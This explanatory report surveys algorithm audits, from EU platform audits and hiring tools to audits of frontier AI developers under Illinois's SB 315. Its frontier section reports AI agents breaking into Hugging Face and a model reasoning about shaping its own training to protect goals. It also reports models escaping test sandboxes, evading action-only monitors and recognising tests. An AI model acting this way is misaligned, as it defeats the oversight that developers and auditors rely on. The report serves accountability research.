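Holznagel mainly criticizes auditors for assessing platforms against the platforms' own reading of the law. In auditing Facebook, EY copied the text of each duty as the criterion and added "management's definition" where one existed. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. It counted users as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven infringements in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours in the country concerned. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

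The auditors can point to the delegated regulation, under which they base the criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this covers only the choice of metrics, since Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the law itself. But the regulation's preamble gives the auditors more support, because it says the conclusion should be "positive with comments" when a platform meets its own benchmark and the auditor has doubts about that benchmark. This rule would steer an auditor who thought 72 hours was too slow towards a pass with a remark. Changing it would be up to the Commission, which wrote it.

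### Documents, tests and recommender systems

Most of the 2024 audits relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and records, according to Zornetta. Auditors also examined samples, but their descriptions are often too vague for a reader to judge the work. For example, EY wrote that it checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content by inspecting "a submission". Holznagel contrasts this with an evaluation of an earlier German law, for which researchers sent platforms a large number of reports and watched what happened.

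More direct checks worked well where auditors made them. Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to Zalando's internal data, got different figures from those in the company's transparency report, and concluded that Zalando had published incorrect information. FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions and disclosed the benchmark. By contrast, Holistic AI found that Wikipedia complied with a duty to use official reporting templates, although the rules setting out those templates had not yet taken effect.

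Testing was weakest for recommender systems. In its report on YouTube, EY wrote that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how the algorithms are designed, run or monitored. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explained that it had examined the algorithms only as far as the Act's specific duties required, and that algorithms have inherent limitations and can repeat their programmers' biases.

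The delegated regulation also gives auditors some justification for not testing algorithms. It requires tests only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary, although its preamble says that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests. Holznagel argues that years of research, journalism and whistleblower evidence should be enough to raise doubts about recommender systems. EY did compare YouTube's code and documentation with the description it gives users, which can show that the description is accurate but not whether the recommendations harm anyone.

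The 2025 reports contain no negative conclusions on the duties specific to recommender systems, which are to explain the main parameters and offer an option without profiling. In 2024, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on these duties were negative. Platforms may well have improved their explanations, but the figures are weak evidence about the systems themselves. The duties don't cover the effects of recommendations, and no service had controls good enough for auditors to rely on them alone.

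### The small number of firms

Zornetta links the reliance on documents to the dominance of large accounting firms, many of which already did business with the platforms they audited. The delegated regulation allows a company's financial auditor to audit its platform too. It also lets a firm form a consortium or subcontract part of the work, so an accounting firm without experience of recommender systems could bring in people who have it. But adding specialists would not remove the incentive seen at X, because the platform could still replace the whole team the following year.

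### What publication and follow-up add

Even weak audits have made some useful facts public. Outsiders learned from EY's report that Facebook allowed seven infringements before a 24-hour block. The rules require the contract to accompany the report, so Holznagel could trace the lack of legal interpretation to what EY and Meta had agreed. Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, has put the reports in a searchable library, which makes it easier to follow one duty across companies and years.

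The public versions still leave out a lot. Platforms may redact sensitive information, and in BDO's report on X the appendix on test procedures and sampling is one page of 86. BDO also limits the report's intended users to X, the Commission and the national regulator, and accepts responsibility only to X unless it agrees otherwise in writing. Researchers and X's users can read the opinion, but they would probably struggle to hold BDO liable for it.

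Follow-up shows whether platforms acted on earlier findings. KPMG found short-term corrections to how platforms handle reports of illegal content, but little evidence that the corrections would last. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

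An auditor can only repeat such a finding, while the Commission can impose a fine or clarify the rules. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their measures with them, so auditors have a benchmark that the platforms didn't write. On 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week call for evidence on how the Act has worked, ahead of a review due by November 2027. In that review, the Commission could write similar benchmarks for recommender systems and decide whether auditors may stay silent during an investigation.

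## Judging finished audits of individual systems

An audit of one system is easier to judge than the EU's platform audits, which cover dozens of duties at once. A reader can judge much of it by asking who appointed and paid the auditor, which criteria applied, what access the auditor had, what the auditor measured, what the result was, and what changed afterwards. Reports often cover those later changes poorly because the auditor has usually left by then.

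### pymetrics and the test before release

pymetrics screens applicants with online games instead of CVs. For each job, typically 50 to 100 of the employer's successful staff play the games, and a model learns what distinguishes them from other players. It then recommends applicants who play in a similar way.

In 2020 pymetrics hired a team from Northeastern University for an audit whose "third-party" label other researchers later disputed. According to the contract, pymetrics paid $104,465 in three instalments. It could read the report 30 days before publication, have trade secrets removed and have its repairs mentioned, but it could not edit the findings.

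The auditors examined a narrow question, whether pymetrics's software tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release, as the company said it did. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they agreed beforehand not to question the choice of rule or groups, and not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black men. They also left open whether the games measure anything that matters in a job.

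The auditors had unusually good access to pymetrics' system. They received the source code and the working files for seven completed client projects, including the full data for one of them. They kept their test methods secret from the company. But pymetrics selected the files, and the auditors assumed it was acting in good faith. Their only check on that assumption was to watch an employee build and release a model.

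The code calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use race or sex as an input. The auditors tried to get a biased model through the test by supplying manipulated data about an employer's staff, and failed each time. But they found that the software let employees skip the test and release a model anyway. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

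The auditors also found that some ethnic groups had more missing game data than others. pymetrics filled the gaps with the median player's values, which could have hidden a disparity. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the model they examined still met the four-fifths rule at all but the strictest cut-offs.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports that pymetrics passed the audit and states the qualifications alongside that verdict. The public version lacks the section on model training, which the team removed at the company's request. Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, repeated one limit in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), saying that the team had not tested whether the assessments were valid. The company's chief executive, Frida Polli, described the work more broadly in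 Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, saying that the team had audited the tests to ensure they didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender. Her description sounds like a finding about applicants, but the auditors had checked a procedure that the company ran before any applicant took the tests.

### What happened to pymetrics' real applicants

Five years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined the applicants themselves, analysing about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

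The tool met the four-fifths rule when all the positions were pooled. The researchers also calculated the ratios for each position separately. They counted a ratio below 0.8 as adverse impact only if the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all jobs pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
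| Impact ratio, all jobs pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with an adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 | 47 of 883 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have advanced. The true numbers could be higher, because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race.

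These results don't show that the 2021 auditors made a mistake. They had tested models on a reference set of earlier players with equal numbers from each group, and warned that such a set might not resemble the people who apply for a given job. They offered pymetrics's yearly re-tests on real applicants as reassurance, but those re-tests were outside the audit's scope. The later data also includes models from before the audit. Still, an employer who read "passed" in 2021 had learned little about how the models would perform on its own applicants.

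The guide that pymetrics gave the auditors already told staff to calculate the ratios by position and location, but the company's own published analysis reported pooled figures. In June 2023 the tool was audited again, this time for New York City's law. The auditor's task was to give an opinion on the company's assertions about its bias testing, according to BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023).

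Bommasani and colleagues also measured how often applicants are rejected everywhere they apply, a harm that an audit for a single employer would miss. pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, so several rejections can come from the same judgement. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than chance would explain. When the researchers had 495 models score 939 sampled applicants, they found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least 52. But an applicant choosing realistically among jobs would need to apply to about 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

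The study is limited evidence against the tool because the researchers could not measure who would have done the jobs well. It is unclear whether the findings led to any change. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### HireVue and the charge of audit washing

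HireVue's software scored candidates on recorded video interviews and games. HireVue hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which carried out the audit in April and May 2020. In the case ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the audit of HireVue's assessment an extended conversation. The audit had few fixed criteria apart from the four-fifths rule. The auditors asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessment could fail them. The auditors and HireVue then agreed which concerns were most pressing and what the company would do about them.

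Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents and did not analyse its data or models independently. This was apparently a choice of method, since HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited the auditors' access in any way.

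The conversation did lead to one specific discovery, that the share of videos HireVue set aside for human scoring differed between ethnic groups. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos overall because they contained too little to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit revealed the difference. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause, and minority candidates gave them more often. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap between groups in referrals to human scorers. It is unclear whether this helped the candidates, because the report doesn't include their new scores or describe how human reviewers had treated them before.

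ORCAA listed other changes as finished, in progress or planned, but relied on HireVue's account of their status. It wrote that the case it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The audit excluded assessments built for a particular client.

In its January press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the case "representative". It did not mention the excluded assessments or the unverified changes. Several publications accused the company of mischaracterising the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that turning the analysis into marketing material was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

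HireVue replied that the release named the specific use and that anyone could get the report. Zuloaga said ORCAA had asked to focus on one case, and that the case they chose overlapped substantially with what most candidates experience. Brookings was less satisfied with the report's publication, because readers had to accept a nondisclosure agreement to see it.

The charge is partly right. HireVue didn't hide that the audit concerned an assessment for early-career candidates, and it published more than the law required. But it described the case as representative when its own auditor had written that it might not be. ORCAA shares some of the responsibility, because "work as advertised" is a strong conclusion for an auditor that ran no tests, and the phrase was likely to appear in a headline.

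The same press release announced that HireVue had stopped analysing candidates' faces in new assessments, which could wrongly suggest that the audit prompted the change. According to the company's account in Maurer (2021), *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, HireVue made the decision in March 2020, before the audit, because language analysis had improved enough that it no longer needed the facial data. EPIC (2021), a privacy group, stressed that the announcement came a year after its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. Whatever the reason, ORCAA's own table shows that the removal began before its audit.

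HireVue later commissioned specialists in workplace psychology to review its methods. In April 2021 it announced that the reviewers had reported no weakness that critically undermined its approach. In March 2025 civil rights groups filed a complaint on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who had been denied a promotion at the software company Intuit, alleging that HireVue's technology works worse for deaf and non-white applicants (Public Justice, 2025). According to HR Dive, the woman had asked for human-generated captions. The allegations concern a later use of the product, but ORCAA had described making the assessments work for disabled people as "an ongoing project", and it published no results for deaf candidates to compare with the complaint.

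### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

Neither vendor had to publish an audit, and both chose what the auditor would examine. A state auditor can make that choice itself. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the national government spends money and carries out policy, used a risk analysis to pick nine algorithms at nine organisations for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). One algorithm helped send traffic fines to the right address, and another helped award housing benefit.

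The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the court had written its own in 2021 after consulting many government organisations. They cover governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics. Consulting the bodies that might be audited made the requirements more practical, but it also gave them some influence over the criteria they would be judged by.

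Six of the nine algorithms did not meet the requirements. The problems ranged from poor checks on performance or effects to possible bias, data leaks and unauthorised access, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. The organisations that fell short included the police, the justice ministry's migration directorate and the national office for identity data.

The court deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are unsound. Failing a requirement also doesn't show that anyone was treated unfairly, because an algorithm would count among the six that failed whether it had weak password controls or a biased model.

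The junior minister for digitalisation used the findings to improve the government's rules. The Social Insurance Bank stopped using its algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) warns that stopping use of an algorithm has risks too, since staff have more to do by hand and get fewer warnings of possible misuse. Taking a system out of use is therefore weak evidence that an audit made people better off, unless somebody also checks what replaced it.

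The court has continued its audits and examines three algorithms a year, according to a ministerial letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In 2024 it also published an inventory of AI at 70 government organisations, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. The organisations reported 433 systems that they used or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Auditing them all at three a year would take about 144 years, so the choice of systems matters at least as much as the quality of each audit.

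### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used a model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. In 2021 the city's audit office warned that the score might depend on gender and residential area, as Compact recounts. A member of parliament asked for action on local governments' algorithms, but the interior minister declined to order a central investigation, partly because that is the municipalities' responsibility. Rotterdam stopped using the model that year.

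Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and its training data, which outsiders almost never get for a system of this kind. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes how they changed one characteristic at a time and watched the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could all raise it. Because they had the model, they could show which inputs moved the score, which they could not have learned from a list of people investigated. Their work came too late to stop the model, but it gave the public evidence for a suspicion the audit office had raised two years earlier.

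Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an account in June 2025. The city consulted experts and welfare recipients, some of whom opposed the project altogether, and tested the model for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged men and people without Dutch nationality more often than others. After the developers gave different weights to the cases in the training data, the gap largely closed on past applications.

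In 2023 the city piloted the model on new applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction: the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project.

The two cities and pymetrics had a similar difficulty, which is that a model can meet a fairness criterion on one set of people and miss it on the next. Amsterdam noticed within months because it had planned a pilot, measured errors by group and was willing to cancel. The reweighted model would probably have passed an audit that used only past data.

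### Gender Shades and the companies it named

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, classified them by skin type and gender, and ran them through the public versions of the products. They did not ask the companies for permission, and they needed no code or internal documents, only the correct answer for each photograph. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so she had a tie to one of the audited companies, but the paper reported Microsoft's errors along with the others.

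Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first study had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women. For lighter-skinned men, no product in either test had an error rate above 1%.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
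| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Raji told The Markup that the first study named companies to start a public conversation. The figures are consistent with naming having led companies to improve. All three named companies improved sharply within about a year, while Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates in 2018 much like those of the named companies in 2017. If better technology alone explained the improvement, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too.

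But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have improved just as much from a worse start, and without their earlier figures we can't calculate the effect of naming companies. The sample of five companies is also very small, and the researchers didn't randomly choose which three to name first. Naming came with private notice to the companies, press coverage and a published method, any of which could have prompted the repairs.

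The named companies also knew what the test looked like, and the repeat used the same photographs, so they could have improved their products more for portraits of politicians than for faces in general. A second, unseen set of photographs would have shown whether they had. Even so, this is the only case here in which outsiders measured a deployed product, published the result and then measured it again in the same way.

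### What separates the audits that changed a system

| Audit | Who appointed and paid | Criteria | Access | What the auditor measured | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics, 2020–21 | The vendor | Four-fifths rule, as the vendor applied it | Code, documents, sample data | Whether the pre-release test worked | Passed | No major repair required |
| pymetrics, 2026 | Researchers, using the vendor's data | Four-fifths rule for each position | Scores of real applicants | Impact ratios and repeated rejection | Adverse impact in some positions | No public response from the owner |
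| HireVue, 2020 | The vendor | Four-fifths rule and stakeholders' concerns | Documents and interviews | No independent measurement | "Work as advertised" | Several changes, unverified |
| Dutch government, 2022 | The state auditor | Its own framework | Inside the organisations | Compliance in five areas | Six of nine fell short | Rules revised, one system withdrawn |
| Rotterdam, 2023 | Journalists | Unequal treatment | Model and training data | Effect of each characteristic on the score | Higher scores for some vulnerable groups | The city had already stopped |
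| Amsterdam, 2023 pilot | The city | Equal rates of wrongful flags | Full | Errors on new applications | Bias returned, reversed | Project cancelled |
| *Gender Shades*, 2018–19 | Researchers | Equal accuracy across groups | Public product | Errors by skin type and gender | Large gaps | Named companies improved |

Deeper access did not reliably lead to more change. *Gender Shades* had the least access, and the pymetrics auditors had some of the most. Access determined what an auditor could explain, but change depended more on whether somebody had both the power and a reason to act. As Raji told The Markup, "You can have a quality audit and still not get accountability from the company". Amsterdam's officials could cancel their own project and had to answer to politicians and welfare recipients. Microsoft and IBM had a reason to act because they appeared in the same table as a competitor.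 HireVue could decide for itself which concerns to address and when to call them resolved.

The audits with the clearest consequences produced a figure for a specific group, which made it obvious what needed repair. General verdicts don't identify what to repair, and neither did the laboratories' audits of DNA software. A second measurement then shows whether the repair worked, as one did for Epic's sepsis model. New York's published audits seldom allow this before-and-after comparison.

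Seven cases can't prove any of this, especially since audits that changed something are more likely to become well known. But the conditions are easy to copy. Before the audit of the hiring tool begins, the employer could commit in writing to stop using the ranking for warehouse jobs if the women's impact ratio is below 0.8. It could also pay in advance for the same auditor to repeat the calculation six months later on applicants the vendor has not yet seen.

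## Auditing the developers of the most capable AI models

A hiring tool does one job for known customers, and an auditor can measure how well it performs. A frontier developer trains general-purpose models that people can use for almost anything, and some of the danger arises before customers have access to them. Thieves could copy a model from the company's servers, or employees could deploy an untested version on internal systems. Tests of the finished model would reveal neither problem, so the auditor has to examine the company as well as its products.

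OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An auditor who could read internal messages and interview staff might have learned of those concerns, which querying the model alone would not have revealed.

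### What the auditor checks

A frontier developer might make claims like these:

| Developer's claim | What tests of the model can show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model won't help anyone build a biological weapon | How one version answers a set of dangerous questions | The version without filters, and the results of every test the developer ran |
| Nobody can steal the model | Almost nothing | Records of who can reach the model's weights, and the results of attempted break-ins |
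| The company would hold back a model that crossed its danger threshold | Whether the model crossed it | Minutes of past release decisions, and interviews with people who objected |
| Staff use new models only after a safety review | Nothing | Logs of internal use, to compare with the dates of the reviews |

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues give the outside auditor of a frontier developer two jobs. The auditor checks whether what the company says about safety and security is true, and also judges how its systems and conduct measure up to the standards that apply. Both jobs require deep but secure access to information that the company doesn't publish. Evaluation against standards matters because an auditor who only verified claims would have to pass a developer that fully complied with its own weak policy.

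The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the model; theft of models or user data; and social harms that build up through use, such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at software, computing hardware and governance together. Otherwise they may test one component and draw a conclusion about the whole company, which the proposal calls an abstraction error.

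Brundage and colleagues argue that more openness wouldn't be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Some of these researchers work for organisations that could sell or carry out the audits, including AIUC and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. That gives them an interest in the proposal, but also direct knowledge of what developers let outsiders see.

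### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal grades audits by how far a reader can rely on the findings.

| Level | Basis of the audit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
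| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company might claim that its staff use new models only after a safety review. At AAL-1, an auditor might test one model and accept the company's list of where staff use it. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare the logs of internal use with the review dates and question the engineers. A dishonest company could still leave a whole project out of the logs. To rule that out, the auditor would need evidence the company can't falsify, perhaps an independent record of what its chips were computing. The proposal calls for research and pilot audits to make the two highest levels possible.

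Most outside assessments fall short even of AAL-1, because they rely on public information and public products. Readers often can't tell the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds more generally, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations also omit how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its responses vary.

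An audit's level describes the strength of its evidence, not the safety of the company. If one developer failed an AAL-2 audit and a competitor passed an AAL-1 audit, the failed audit would still be more informative. A developer that advertised its level without the findings would be audit washing.

### What outside evaluators did in 2026

Anthropic has gone furthest in describing the access it gives evaluators. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the previous year. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

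If METR's access matches the description, it is much broader than what OpenAI gave the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. A team that can see what an employee sees can follow up an unexpected answer and learn of documents it wouldn't have known to request. But Anthropic chose the evaluators, and its announcement gives the company's account of the arrangement. METR's published assessments will be better evidence of how it works, especially if they list what METR asked for and didn't get.

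Other evaluators have produced findings about models without auditing the companies. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. The report warns about one model's behaviour, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the developer's own checks had caught that behaviour.

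The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes tests in which evaluators told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes. Recent models were more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions, so an auditor can't assume that monitoring which worked on last year's model still works. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that auditing methods are developing more slowly than the systems they evaluate. Auditing is also harder when models recognise that they are being tested.

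METR's independence is in dispute too. A lead investigator on the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

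METR's refusal of funding from developers removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on them for access. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew its agreement with METR. A contract guaranteeing access for several years would protect METR, just as a long engagement at a fixed fee would protect a commercial auditor.

### The dismissals at OpenAI and contact with METR

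Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

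The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public facts don't establish who is right, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. Either way, the dispute could affect later audits, because an engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with METR may give the next auditor shorter answers. The developer and the evaluator should agree in writing, before any interviews, what staff may disclose and through which channel. Staff should also be able to speak to the evaluator without a manager present.

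### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo outside audits. It passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Levi and colleagues report that the governor signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Earlier rules in California, New York and the EU rely mostly on developers' own disclosures, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the Illinois law's main addition.

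The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's full text in May. Senators adopted two later amendments on the same day, so the enacted wording may differ in places.

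| Subject | Requirement | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The developer hires an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, if that is later | When the auditor must finish |
| Competence | The auditor has "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models | Who decides whether an auditor is competent |
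| Method | The auditor follows generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | Which standards, and what level of assurance |
| Access | The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes | Whether "materials" covers the model itself or interviews with staff |
| Report | The auditor covers compliance, material deviations, internal controls, methods, evidence, audit staff and conflicts of interest | What counts as "substantially complied" |
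| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report | Who checks that the redactions are justified |

The Illinois law concerns "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A developer's passing the audit would therefore be no evidence that a hiring tool built on its model ranks men and women fairly.

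Each covered developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, secures unreleased models and manages its own internal use of them. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds. If a framework treated a model as dangerous only once it could design a new pathogen without human help, the auditor could confirm that the company applied this threshold, but the clause does not require the auditor to assess whether it is too high. Facebook's auditors similarly checked complaints against a 72-hour limit that Facebook had chosen.

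The section that the auditor checks also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company would therefore risk breaking the law if it called its framework strict while knowing that it wasn't. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so on a literal reading an auditor could leave it out of the audit.

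Developers may impose security measures on the auditor, including review on their premises and limits on taking notes, copying, or keeping material. These limits make sense for a document that would help someone steal a model, but if a developer applied them to everything, the auditor might leave with almost no working papers. Keeping a sealed audit file at the company and a record of its contents elsewhere would protect the secrets and still let a second auditor check the work.

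The developer also makes the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns permit. Under the amendment, even the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to a redacted copy, although another clause allows for the possibility that they hold unredacted ones. This is a serious weakness because the officials who enforce the law may have to judge a redaction without seeing the removed text.

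Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, so the published finding will probably worry developers more than the fine.

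### Which companies and models the thresholds catch

The audit duty applies only to companies that have trained a "frontier model" and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

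On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a reason to doubt the first threshold in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that public estimates of this figure had typically been too high.

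A company with sufficient revenue counts as a large frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold. But its framework has to cover only its frontier models. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company whose framework left out most of its recent releases, including some of its best. A company with no models above the threshold would need no audit, however capable its models were.

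Outsiders can't easily check which models are above the threshold, since Anthropic lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive details it can't share publicly. New York's hiring law has the same flaw, because only the employer knows the facts that determine whether it applies. Illinois could require every developer above a certain revenue to have an outsider confirm its figures, even if the developer says its models fall below the threshold.

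The problem is likely to grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halves each year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in July 2026 would take about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in January 2028, when the audits begin. A developer could then match its ability while staying well below the threshold.

A computing threshold is useful because a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it, and nobody has to agree on a test of ability. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lower figure, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would cover more models. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with progress, but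 someone has to measure performance and settle the close cases. Illinois could cover any model that meets either test.

The revenue threshold would also exempt a start-up that has a leading model and $5 billion from investors but only $100 million in sales. The exemption spares small companies the expense of an audit, but a model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

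### A profession that doesn't exist yet

Bramwell's objection that Illinois has ordered an audit by "a profession that does not exist" is strongest here. Accountants know how to examine controls, but they seldom know how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. The people who do know have often worked for the developers or hope to. If no suitable auditor exists in January 2028, a developer will have to hire an unsuitable one or break the law.

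The usual reply is that demand for audits will create a supply of auditors. People don't train for work that no customer wants, and firms had 18 months from the signing of the law to prepare. Few auditors are needed, too. If the law covered ten developers and each audit took 20 people six months, the work would occupy 100 people full time for a year.

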